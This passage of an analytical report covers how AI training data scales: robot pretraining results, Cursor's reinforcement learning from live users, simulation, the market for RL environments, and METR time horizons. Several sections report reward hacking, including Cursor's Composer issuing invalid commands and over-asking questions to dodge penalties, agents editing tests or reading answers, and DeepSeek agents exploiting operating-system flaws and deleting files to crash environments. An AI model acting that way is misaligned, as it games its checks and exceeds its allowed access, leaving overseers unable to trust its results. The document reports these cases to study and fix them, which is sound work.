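where L is the error in predicting the next action, D is the number of recorded action sequences, and D_c and α are constants for each set of tasks. The text gives no value for α, so the formula alone does not tell a reader what doubling the data would achieve. It also has no floor. The company uses it to predict performance with a billion action sequences.

Generalist checked the trend on real robots in blind comparisons, and success rates rose with the amount of pretraining data. A model with 1 billion parameters soon stopped benefiting from more data, while models with 6 and 7 billion kept improving.

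The company also says that quality and diversity matter more than volume. In its published results, it compares eight collections from three data suppliers, and the prediction errors within each group of tasks differ by less than 5%. The company did not also vary the amount of data, so these results can't show which matters more.

At the end of 2025, Generalist was adding more than 10,000 hours of data a week, about what 250 people could record in 40-hour weeks. Collecting data at this rate therefore mainly takes money and organisation. But if each doubling of the data brings a similar gain, progress slows when the rate of collection stays constant. Doubling half a million hours at 10,000 a week takes almost a year, and the next doubling takes about two. The company says its rate is accelerating, but the rate would have to double every year for the data to keep doubling every year.

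In April 2026, Generalist announced GEN-1, with more than half a million hours behind it. The pretraining data came from devices that people wore as they worked, and none came from robots. For each task, the model then practised on about an hour of robot data. The success rates were:

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
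| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

The company's headline averages of 19%, 64% and 99% match these three tasks. It acknowledges that some other tasks did not reach 99%.

The first two columns are a fair test of whether pretraining on human recordings helps, because they compare GEN-0 with the same model without pretraining. The improvement from GEN-0 to GEN-1 is much harder to interpret. The average failure rate fell from about 36% to 1% while the data less than doubled. If data alone had caused this, the scaling exponent would have to be nearly 6, more than ten times the exponent in the gripper study. Most of the improvement must have come from other changes, and Generalist lists many candidates, including more compute, better pretraining, RL, human guidance and new inference-time methods.

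Even without a control group, a report like this can still establish that something is possible, such as a robot folding 200 boxes in a row with little robot data. But it cannot separate the effects of changes that the company made together, and it does not provide a basis for predicting the results of the next half-million hours.

Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (August 2026) describes a model that, after more than eight months of pretraining, could watch a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds and repeat the task with no change to its weights. It succeeded 59% of the time on ten short tasks, such as opening a jar. Ten training updates on five minutes of data raised this to 83%. Generalist had not trained the model specifically to learn from examples, so it is the closest parallel in robotics to GPT-3, and to the kind of adaptability that Barnett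 and colleagues expect from varied training. But the company changed the model's design during pretraining and did not compare it with a model trained on the same number of hours from fewer places, so either breadth or size may have produced the ability.

### What Waymo's scaling law measures

Cars record data wherever they go, so the supply problem is less severe. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) used 447,000 hours of driving data from the robotaxi company Waymo. Human drivers made all of the nearly 6 million drives, in cities including San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. The models take five seconds of traffic as input and predict how up to eight road users will move over the next eleven seconds.

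Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 driving models of up to 118 million parameters and fitted the usual power law, with a floor, to prediction loss as a function of training compute. For every tenfold increase in compute, the best results came from making the model about 4.3 times as large and using about 2.8 times as many examples. At equal compute, the best driving model was about one-fiftieth the size of the best language model, so a driving model needs far more data for its size. They suspect that this is because models need many examples to learn rare situations.

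The curve bends as if it were approaching the floor, perhaps because some of what other drivers do is unpredictable. Baniodeh and colleagues also suggest that the bend could come from repeated passes over a limited dataset or from details that the cars' sensors did not pass on. If limited data is the cause, collecting more driving data would lower the floor.

They also let the models drive in simulation for 30 seconds at a time. A run failed if the car collided or travelled a much longer or shorter distance than the human driver had. Failures fell as compute increased, much as prediction loss did. The Tsinghua researchers had instead scored real attempts, because prediction error often did not match the robot's actual performance. Baniodeh and colleagues argue that mismatches in earlier driving research came from comparing models of different designs. Prediction error may therefore be a reasonable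 guide within one family of models, but a scaling law for prediction error still needs to be checked against real performance.

The laws cannot easily be combined, because they relate different inputs to different kinds of error:

| Source | Amount of data | Places | Measure | Fitted form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* | up to 120 demonstrations per place | 1 to 32 | shortfall from a perfect robot score | power law in places, no floor |
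| *π0.5* | about 400 hours from mobile robots | 3 to 104 | progress on household chores | none |
| Zheng and colleagues | 1,000 to 20,000 hours | 9,869 scenes in most of the full set | error in predicting hand movements | straight line against the logarithm of hours |
| Generalist (GEN-0) | up to 270,000 hours | thousands | error in predicting the next action | power law in action sequences, no floor |
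| Baniodeh and colleagues | 447,000 hours | several cities | error in predicting traffic | power law in compute, with a floor |

Only the first two studies varied the number of places while holding the amount of data constant, and they are the smallest. The large collections show that more real-world data helps, but not whether its variety is the reason. Baniodeh and colleagues, for instance, did not compare models trained on data from one city with models trained on data from five.

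### Training on the behaviour of users

Software companies with many users get data from the real world as a by-product. The code editor Cursor has an autocomplete model, Tab, that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain its reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and no suggestion earns nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

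0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model should speak up only when p is above 25%. The actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether it leads to further ones.

Each update requires data from the current version of the model, so Cursor releases a version, collects users' reactions and trains again every 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If demand was otherwise the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The model had mainly learned when not to make a suggestion, which improves the product but is weak evidence that the model got better at programming.

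Cursor later applied the idea to Composer, a coding agent that carries out whole requests. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours in which the company turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, updates the weights, and runs tests to catch a version that has become worse. In a comparison on live users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and responses came 10.3% faster.

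These gains are small, but they are better evidence than a comparison between product generations, because users tried both versions over the same period. They show that training on live use improved this model, but not how the improvement depends on the amount of data or the variety of users' projects, so nobody can fit a scaling law to them.

The Tab method also works even though developers cannot reset real situations between attempts, because it scores each suggestion separately and averages over a huge number of users. But the method is noisy, and Jackson and colleagues say that Composer needs large batches of interactions to make progress, which gives an advantage to companies that already have many users.

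Composer learned to exploit flaws in its training. Cursor initially discarded examples in which the agent issued an invalid command, so the agent learned to issue one on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid the penalty. Later it learned to ask the user questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. Cursor fixed the first problem by counting invalid commands as failures and the second by changing the reward.

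Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when the users are real, because a simulation just records a higher score. But real users are only a partial safeguard, since a company will not always track the measure that would reveal a problem. Cursor noticed its agent's excessive questions by monitoring how often the agent edited code.

Live use also favours short tasks. Users currently react to Composer's edits within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work for hours between replies, so users would give fewer but clearer judgements, each on a finished piece of work. Real use would then supply the long tasks that are scarce in training, but each user would provide far fewer tasks than now.

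### Recording workplaces

A company without millions of users has to record other people's work or buy recordings. The data that Zheng and colleagues used is an example of what is available. Retail and consumer goods make up 20% of it, and fashion, repair services, and food and drink about 12% each. Homes account for less than 10%. The most common settings include flower shops, woodworking shops and businesses that repair electronics or furniture. Generalist obtains data through several outside partners, and this includes recordings of specific tasks and of people doing whatever they like. The company compares how much each partner's data improves its models and uses the results to decide what to collect next.

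Consent may limit this supply more than cost does. A head-mounted camera records customers, colleagues and computer screens as well as the wearer's hands. The owner of a flower shop can probably get consent from a few employees, but a hospital or a bank would have to protect people who never agreed to be recorded. Healthcare is one of the small categories in the video collection, though that may be partly because robot developers want manual work. Records of office work would be more useful for training software agents, but they are full of confidential documents. Live training has a similar limit, because a business with secret code has good reason to keep it out of anyone's training data. The number of hours available could therefore grow quickly and still include very little of some of the most valuable kinds of work.

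### Simulations built from real scenes

Simulation could help developers get more training data from what they manage to collect. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes a system that starts from one real task, such as packing a box with two arms. The system captures the robot, its sensors, the surroundings, the objects and some demonstrations, and rebuilds them as an interactive simulation. It then varies the lighting, clutter, camera angle, physics and position of the objects to make thousands of versions. World Labs reports that robots trained entirely in such simulations can do the real task, and that simulation results predict which of several models will do better on the real robot.

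If these results hold up widely, simulation would remove two of the main drawbacks of real practice, which are the time spent resetting objects after each attempt and the damage from failures. Testing would also be cheaper, so researchers could run thousands of trials where they now run twenty. But the simulation has to behave like the real world. World Labs notes that weight and friction are often uncertain, and that cables and packaging bend in ways that simple models do not capture.

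Thousands of versions of one task also offer less variety than thousands of places. In both the software experiments and the gripper study, new environments helped more than extra data from the same one. Varying the light and clutter in a simulated kitchen should help more than repeating the same demonstration, but the cupboards and appliances stay the same. To vary those too, developers would need to capture many real scenes or generate new ones that are realistic enough. To measure how far simulated variation can replace real-world data collection, they could train one robot on a hundred real kitchens and another on ten real kitchens with ten simulated variations each, then test both in homes new to them.

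Vedder is confident that robots will need RL in simulations built from real scenes, because imitation leaves them unreliable and people cannot keep correcting them on every new task. Generalist's results are only a partial counterexample. GEN-1.5 learned without simulated data, but its tasks were short, and GEN-1 used RL to reach its high success rates.

In software, simulation already supplies much of the growth in training data. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, even though it had live users to learn from. In one type of task, an agent removes a feature from a real codebase, and the model in training has to rebuild it so that the original tests pass. Cursor can make as many of these tasks as it likes and let the model attempt each one repeatedly. Its engineers find the programmer much harder to simulate than the computer, so real users' reactions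 remain valuable even where tasks are plentiful.

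## What AI companies buy, build and report

Cursor makes many of its own training tasks, but AI companies also buy tasks and environments from outside suppliers. AI companies rarely publish experiments on their largest models like the ones He and colleagues ran on small models. The prices these companies pay and the methods they describe are therefore mostly indirect evidence of what they think works.

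### Buyers and sellers

For their early 2026 study, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at start-ups that build environments, newer AI companies, and leading labs, nine on calls and nine in writing. Four more people checked the findings without adding to them. A sample of 18 is enough to show which practices exist and which worries recur, but not to establish an average price or a market share. The founders in the sample also have a commercial interest in describing a growing market. The most reliable statements are those on which buyers and sellers agree, such as the usual price of a task.

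Mathematics and coding tasks came first. Coding is still a large market, but mathematics may be shrinking. One founder said that mathematics tasks are easy to make but help less with other abilities. Demand is growing fastest for office tasks, such as filing an expense report or updating customer records in a copy of Salesforce. Another founder said that labs look for work that is both valuable and easy to measure. The labs seem to want skill at particular jobs more than variety for its own sake.

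Specialist start-ups sell environments, as do older data-labelling firms such as Mercor and Surge, which can staff a large project quickly. Labs also build environments themselves, which avoids paying a supplier's margin and keeps the labs' priorities secret. Some software companies work with labs on their own products, while others resist. Amazon has sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping agent and blocks most AI agents from its site.

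Sellers often do not know how labs use their environments, so they can hardly know whether the environments improved a model. Most requests are for RL, but labs also use environments to record successful attempts for a model to imitate. One founder said that labs behind the leaders tend to prefer imitation.

### What an environment costs

Barber and Denain collected these prices:

| Item | Price |
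|---|---|
| Replica of a website | about $20,000 |
| Detailed replica of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| One task | usually $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Contract with a supplier | often six or seven figures per quarter |
| Compute for training on one task | about $2,400 |

The first figure comes from SemiAnalysis, the second from a single interviewee, and the last is an estimate by Mechanize. Exclusive rights cost four or five times as much, so several labs may be training on the same cheaper tasks.

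The compute for training on a task usually costs more than the task itself, so cheaper tasks can cost more overall if many of them are faulty. Suppose one supplier charges $200 per task and half of its tasks are sound, while another charges $2,000 and 95% are sound. If the developer spends $2,400 on compute for every task, including the faulty ones, each sound task costs $5,200 from the first supplier and about $4,600 from the second.

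These prices also change the comparison between new tasks and new worlds. He and colleagues generated tasks for $0.18 each and calculated that a new world was the best use of money only if it cost less than about $40. If that threshold rises in proportion to the price of a task, it would be about $44,000 for $200 tasks and about $440,000 for $2,000 tasks. A $20,000 website replica costs less than either. The ratio of threshold to task price comes from small models and very few worlds, so labs can't use it to work out how much to pay, but expensive replicas are not obviously wasteful when tasks are expensive too.

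### Why good tasks are scarce

Barnett and colleagues hope to turn existing software into training tasks on a huge scale. The people Barber and Denain talked to worried more about quality. Many suppliers use AI to build buggy copies of websites, which one lab researcher called useless for training.

#### Graders that models can fool

The interviewees' most common concern was reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. For example, a model that has to fix a bug can look up the programmers' own fix if the code repository still contains its later history. Builders need many rounds of testing to remove such loopholes. Preventing reward hacking remained a top priority in early 2026, even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year.

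More capable agents can also attack the system around the task. DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind R1, reports in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that its agents frequently attempted reward hacking during RL. Some exploited recently disclosed security flaws in the operating system, some obtained answers through the services that supply software packages, and others crashed their environments by deleting essential files. DeepSeek restricted the agents' access to files and networks and counted each crash as a failed attempt.

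The start-up Prime Intellect found similar problems when it prepared a large public collection of tasks. Its *Scaling Agentic RL*, from July 2026, explains that an agent often works on the same virtual computer that later grades it, so the agent may edit a test or read the expected answer. Prime Intellect hides the grading files until the attempt is over, but regards this as only a partial solution and plans to move grading to a separate computer.

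Graders can also reject correct work. Many coding tasks come from changes that programmers made to real projects, along with the tests they wrote at the time. Such a test may require a particular error message or internal function name. An agent that fixes the bug differently fails the test, and training then makes a good solution less likely.

#### Tasks that are neither impossible nor trivial

Since a model learns nothing from a task that it always fails, several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2% or 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Measuring such low pass rates takes a lot of compute. At a pass rate of 2%, the chance of at least one success is only 15% in eight attempts and 73% in 64. If every attempt fails, the task may be hard or broken, and someone has to solve it independently to find out which.

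One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. At that rate, 94% of groups of eight attempts still contain both successes and failures, so the model can still learn from the task. The reason for dropping it is probably that the model learns more from harder tasks with the same compute.

Tasks therefore stop being useful as models improve. If training triples the odds of success four times, a task's pass rate rises from 3% to just over 70%. A developer needs new tasks to replace it, as well as some with a 0% pass rate that will become useful later. One researcher also wanted tasks to build on shared skills. This fits the finding by Zhu and colleagues that environments with conflicting skills can make a small model worse.

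#### Checking the work

According to Barber and Denain, finding experts to write tasks is easier than managing them. Managing these contractors involves keeping them motivated, checking that they are not just letting a language model do the work, and verifying what they produce. One founder said that only the difficulty of making more tasks at the required quality was limiting the company's revenue.

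Prime Intellect's experience shows how much checking can remove. By October 2025, outside contributors had helped it build up more than 400 environments, of which Prime Intellect had reviewed just over 80. For its 2026 collection, it ran two checks on several sets of coding tasks. The tests had to fail before anyone changed the code, and they had to pass after the original programmers' fix. Prime Intellect retried failures up to ten times, to separate unreliable tests from broken ones. The results were:

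| Set of tasks | Before checking | After checking | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 4,578 | 4,522 | 99% |
| SWE-Lego | 4,432 | 4,323 | 98% |
| Scale-SWE | 20,181 | 17,202 | 85% |
| Multi-SWE | 4,703 | 2,232 | 47% |
| SWE-rebench-V2 | 32,079 | 6,275 | 20% |

Only 52% of these tasks remained overall. The last set lost so many partly because the company dropped whole programming languages whose environments were broken. The checks cannot detect tests that reject other correct fixes, because the original fix always passes its own tests.

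### What the large numbers count

Prime Intellect's collection has about 365,000 tasks in 23 sets, most of them made by other groups, though its title advertises more than 365,000 environments. About 198,000 are software engineering tasks, 29,000 are command-line tasks, and 138,000 are questions to research. Nearly all the research questions come without their own search tool, so the model can search the same web for all of them. The largest software set consists of bugs inserted into working repositories, so one repository can yield many tasks. The total also includes all 32,079 tasks from SWE-rebench-V2, not just the 6,275 that passed the checks. The collection is a valuable public supply of tasks, but it must contain far fewer than 365,000 distinct environments.

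In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek describes an agent that generates environments. Given a subject such as travel planning, the agent collects data from the web, stores it in a database and writes functions for searching it. It then writes a simple task, a solution and a program that checks answers, and makes the task harder in stages. In one task, the model plans a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel, restaurant or attraction, and the second day's meal budget depends on the price of the hotel. Finding such a plan takes a long search, but a program can check one easily.

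DeepSeek kept only tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts. This left 1,827 environments with 4,417 tasks, or about 2.4 tasks each. The tasks were still hard. On a sample of 50, an earlier version of the model solved 12% at the first attempt, and GPT-5 solved 62%.

The company's summary mentions more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts together, but only about 5% of the prompts belong to those environments. About 50,000 of the others are questions for an agent that searches the web, and the remaining 31,000 or so use real code repositories or Python notebooks.

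Other developers report larger numbers. *GLM-5* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, describes more than 10,000 coding environments from thousands of repositories in nine programming languages. The repository count is one of the more informative figures because it indicates the number of worlds. He and colleagues had at most eleven repositories. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) mentions about 120,000 environments for its coding agent. If most of them contain a single task, as coding environments often do, this figure is closer to a count of tasks than of worlds.

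The largest figure is for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* describes RL in 51 million sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. AI Engineering's *Kimi K3 Technical Report Clearly explained* gives the same total for training and evaluation together, and adds that the sandboxes came from 1.5 million images, or saved starting states. Each image was therefore used about 34 times on average. The software can also copy a running sandbox, for instance to grade an attempt without disturbing it, so there may be more sandboxes than attempts. Two images may differ only in which bug a repository contains. The 51 million is therefore a measure of how much computing the agents did, and the number of distinct worlds could be thousands of times smaller.

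### Which reports test the effect of environments

*DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that a version of the model with no earlier RL scored substantially higher on three tool-use benchmarks after training only on the generated tasks. Another version, trained with RL only on code and search, did not improve on those benchmarks. The benchmarks' environments and tools had not appeared in the RL training, so the generated tasks must have taught something that carried over.

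The comparison tests the kind of environment rather than the number, because DeepSeek did not train one model on 200 of the environments and another on all 1,827. DeepSeek also does not say that the two versions had the same amount of RL, and their earlier training may have differed. The generated tasks resemble the benchmarks, since both give the model a set of functions to call. In the experiment by Song and colleagues, tool-use environments that were less similar to the test helped about as much as more similar ones. Together, the two results suggest that skills may carry over easily among environments of one broad kind, such as databases with functions, but less easily from coding to tool use.

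Xiaomi's results seem to contradict this. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* identifies environment diversity and compute as two things to scale, and reports that large-scale RL for coding also improved performance on other agent tasks, mathematics and general reasoning. But the training environments included web development and general tool use as well as debugging, so some of the improvement outside coding may have come from direct practice. The report's scaling curve shows performance over the course of training. The compute used and the number of environments encountered both grew during training, so the curve cannot separate their effects.

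*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* makes the strongest claim for environments. DeepSeek introduced no new training algorithms after pretraining and attributes "essentially all of the observed gains" to better and more varied data and environments. This presumably refers only to gains after pretraining, since the base model had also improved.

The claim is plausible, because DeepSeek put most of its effort into producing tasks. It rewards its model for writing tasks that are difficult and correct. For coding, one agent designs a task from a real repository or from an employee's or partner's work session, and another builds the environment and removes anything that would give away the solution. Several other agents attempt the task, another inspects the results, and another fixes any faults. DeepSeek rechecks the tasks whenever it uses them in a new training run. If this works well, it removes much of the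 human management the interviewees complained about. However, an inspector built on the same kind of model as the agent that designed the task may miss the same faults.

However, DeepSeek's charts show performance rising with the number of RL steps. The gains could have come mainly from compute, with environments that were good enough not to limit them. To credit the environments, DeepSeek would have to show that a model trained in the older environments improved less over the same number of steps.

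DeepSeek also increased the number of scaffolds, the programs that give a model its tools and carry out its actions. Changing the scaffold changes the interface, so it can create a new environment under Zhang and colleagues' definition, even if the repository stays the same. Performance improved both when DeepSeek trained on one scaffold and when it trained on several together, but the charts do not compare the two approaches at equal compute.

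DeepSeek also raised the maximum length of an attempt to a million tokens, and performance on very long command-line tasks continued to improve. This is evidence from a large model that longer attempts help in training. But longer attempts also use more compute, so this result does not provide the missing curve for task length.

### What companies expect to gain

The largest spending figure is for planned spending. According to Barber and Denain, The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. For comparison, they cite a projection that OpenAI would spend around $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025.

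Demand seems to have held up more recently. Shao (2026), in *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*, reports that Halluminate, which sells finance environments, has four of the top American labs as customers. The company says its annualised revenue is in the mid-eight figures, so roughly $50 million, or more than $5 million for each of its nine employees. Annualised revenue extends a recent period to a whole year, so a few large contracts can inflate it.

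Investors are also putting money into companies that build environments. Bespoke Labs raised $40 million in July 2026 from backers who included insiders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026). Mercor bought another builder, Deeptune, in the same month, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (2026). These deals are weaker evidence than Halluminate's sales, because an investor can profit as long as labs keep buying environments, even if the environments don't improve the labs' models much.

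Estimates for China cover more than environments. Forbes reported in November 2026 that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* notes that this spending includes some environments, but that nobody has estimated how much of it goes to them.

In principle, a forecaster could work backwards from spending to returns. Suppose the reducible loss depends on the number of environments E and the amount of compute C as

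L = K·E^(−a)·C^(−b)

If prices are constant, a company gets the lowest loss for a given budget by dividing its spending between environments and compute in the ratio of their exponents, a to b. Spending $1 billion on environments and $19 billion on compute would be the best split only if the exponent for environments were a nineteenth of the exponent for compute.

That conclusion is unreliable because the two amounts come from different companies, and OpenAI's compute spending also covers pretraining and other research. The $1 billion may leave out environments that a lab builds itself. The formula also assumes that a lab can buy as many good environments as it wants, but suppliers say they cannot make enough, so a lab may spend much less than it would like to. Even a company that followed the formula exactly would be using its own guesses for a and b.

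Those guesses probably have some basis. Labs can run private comparisons, and many contracts run by the quarter, so a disappointed lab can soon stop buying. Four leading labs paying the same small supplier is better evidence than one lab's plan. But labs could also keep buying to avoid falling behind competitors, since they spend many times more than $1 billion on compute.

The purchases also fit opposite views of how models generalise. A lab could buy a finance environment for variety, as Barnett and colleagues recommend, or because the model needs direct practice at finance work, as Patel would expect. Prime Intellect's *Own Your Intelligence* says the company and NVIDIA built 2,500 verified office tasks to train an NVIDIA model on long office jobs. At the prices in the interviews, such a set would cost between $500,000 and $5 million, which could be worth paying even if the model improved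 only at office work.

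## How forecasters could measure the returns

A lab buys environments based on its own guesses about their value, which may be wrong. To forecast AI progress, an outsider needs to know how much a model improves when its developer uses more environments, longer tasks or more real-world data with the same amount of compute.

For worlds, this quantity is the exponent a in

L − L∞ = K·W^(−a)

where W is the number of distinct worlds in training and L is the error in worlds the model has never seen. Training compute, the base model and the RL algorithm must all stay the same while W changes. For task length, W becomes the human working time of a typical training task, and for real data it becomes the hours of recordings or the number of user interactions.

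With fixed compute, adding worlds or lengthening tasks leaves less practice on each, so the return can be negative, as it was in some of Zhu and colleagues' image experiments. The return can also change with the compute budget, because a developer with more compute can provide enough practice in every new world. A forecaster therefore has little use for an exponent without the compute budget at which it was measured.

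### Why public trends do not reveal it

Barber and Denain note that since OpenAI's o1, labs have widened the range of tasks they train on while also increasing RL compute. Algorithms and base models have improved as well. A chart of capability over time shows the combined effect of all these changes.

Take the formula K·E^(−a)·C^(−b) for the reducible loss again, and suppose that each year a lab uses four times as many environments and five times as much compute, and that its reducible loss halves. Many pairs of exponents fit this record exactly, including these three:

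| Exponent for environments (a) | Exponent for compute (b) | Yearly cut if both grow | Cut if only compute grows | Cut if only environments grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 0.22 | 50% | 29% | 29% |
| 0 | 0.43 | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Extending the trend gives the same forecast for all three rows as long as both inputs keep growing at their old rates. The forecasts differ once one input slows down, which could easily happen, since suppliers already struggle to make enough good tasks. More data can distinguish the rows only if it covers a period when the two inputs grow at clearly different rates.

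Even a large change in one input can be hard to see in the trend. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had thought that much more RL might let models complete 8-hour tasks by August 2025. Progress sped up, but there was no very large jump. The length of tasks models could complete doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024. RL may bring modest returns, or it may have sustained a trend that would otherwise have slowed, since OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed in those years.

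### METR's time horizon

The 135-day figure comes from METR's time horizon, the best-known public measure of the length of tasks AI can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure because benchmark scores are hard to relate to real work.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. Skilled contractors attempt each task, and the geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length. An agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve that relates the agent's success to the logarithm of the human time. It can be written as

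P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/T₅₀)^β)

where t is the human time, T₅₀ is the 50% time horizon and β is the steepness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons at 50% and 80% imply a β of about 1. At that steepness, an agent succeeds on 67% of tasks half as long as its horizon, 33% of tasks twice as long and 9% of tasks ten times as long.

These are averages over very different tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

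#### The values for 2026

METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January, 31 of them at least 8 hours long. On this version, called Time Horizon 1.1, the horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019 and every 131 days since 2023.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which draws on METR's data file, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4.9 hours, with a 95% interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours, so the upper end is about four times the lower. For Claude Opus 4.6, released less than three months later, the upper end was more than twelve times the lower. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on these tasks.

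The interval widens because the model passes most of the longest tasks, so its horizon, the task length at which it would succeed half the time, lies beyond the data. Suppose a model passes 75% of 16-hour tasks and METR has no longer ones. Its horizon is 48 hours if β, the steepness of the fitted curve, is 1, but 100 hours if β is 0.6 and 33 hours if β is 1.5. The estimate therefore depends on the handful of long-task results that determine β.

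On November 20, 2026, METR published new measurements that add much longer tasks, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), the measurements show that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, the three doublings from 5 hours to 40 take about eleven months. However, the human times in the new set are mostly estimates, because few people can be hired to spend weeks on a test task.

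#### What the number can bear

The doubling time is more trustworthy than the horizon itself. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, and counting the attempts at which people failed would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies all horizons by the same number does not affect the doubling time, but the error would not be uniform if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

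The choice of tasks seems to matter more than how people are timed on them. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days with METR's first collection of tasks to 131 days with its second, or about 20%.

Equal multiples of human time are also not equal steps in difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used data from 26 models to estimate how difficulty rises with human time. It hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The leading models passed through this flat range before early 2025, and any input that grew while they did so would look more productive than it was. Outside that range the relation is close to linear, so the flat range cannot explain the fast doubling of 2026.

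METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, since they are self-contained and a program can usually check the result. These properties also make a task suitable for RL. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new set also includes tasks that require judgment, such as designing an AI evaluation. METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. Faisal adds that the best design, from Claude Opus 5.5, was "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model was clearly below it.

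The gap is wide in companies' own work too. The investor Ramez Naam, whose analysis Faisal summarises, used internal data from Google DeepMind and OpenAI to estimate 80% horizons of about 9 and 16 minutes on real tasks. Extrapolations from METR's chart were about 5 and 11 hours, or 33 and 41 times longer. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard expected of an employee. If labs build environments mainly for work that programs can check, a forecaster who looks only at such work will overestimate how far the benefits spread.

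None of these measures includes the inputs used to build or run a model. A longer time horizon could come from a better base model, more RL, more environments, a larger token budget or a better scaffold, and the fitted curve would look the same in each case. Forecasters need other data to work out which of these caused an improvement.

A model's time horizon could still be a good outcome measure in an experiment. If a developer trains two models that differ only in their environments and tests both on the same tasks, the ratio of their horizons is informative even if every estimate of how long the tasks take humans is wrong by a factor of two.

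### What to count as the input

The input is harder to measure than the output, because companies choose what to count. Each of the obvious measures can grow without any useful growth in training data:

| Measure | What a developer should report | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct worlds | Number of separate repositories, apps or sites | Two worlds may be near copies, or differ greatly in quality |
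| Expert hours | Time people would need to do the tasks, and time spent building them | A thousand similar mathematics problems add up quickly |
| Task length | Share of RL compute spent on tasks of each length | An average hides the spread |
| Interaction | Number of actions and pieces of feedback, as well as hours | Hours include waiting and depend on the speed of the system |
| Spending | Cost of external and internal work, separately | Prices differ with exclusivity and detail, and may change over time |

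Averages are especially misleading for task length. A collection with one 100-hour task and 99 six-minute tasks has an average of about 66 minutes, the same as a collection in which every task takes 66 minutes, but only the first contains a long project. The share of compute used on tasks of each length is more informative than the share of tasks, because a developer may attempt some tasks far more often than others.

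Spending is the easiest measure to find and probably the worst. One founder told Barber and Denain that labs had recently brought substantially more of the work in-house. Payments to suppliers could therefore fall while the supply of environments grows.

#### How a wrong count changes the forecast

He and colleagues estimated an exponent of 0.44 for worlds. If that is right, ten times as many worlds would cut the reducible loss by about 64%, since 10^(−0.44) is 0.36. If a company announces ten times as many environments but they come from only twice as many worlds, the cut would be about 26%, ignoring any benefit from the structural variants within each world.

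A wrong count also makes the next forecast wrong. Someone who saw the loss fall by 26% and believed that the number of worlds had grown tenfold would infer an exponent of 0.13. If the company later collected ten times as many real worlds, that forecaster would expect another 26% fall, but the loss would fall by 64%. Conversely, a forecaster who applies the experiments' exponent of 0.44 to a company's headline count will expect far too large a fall.

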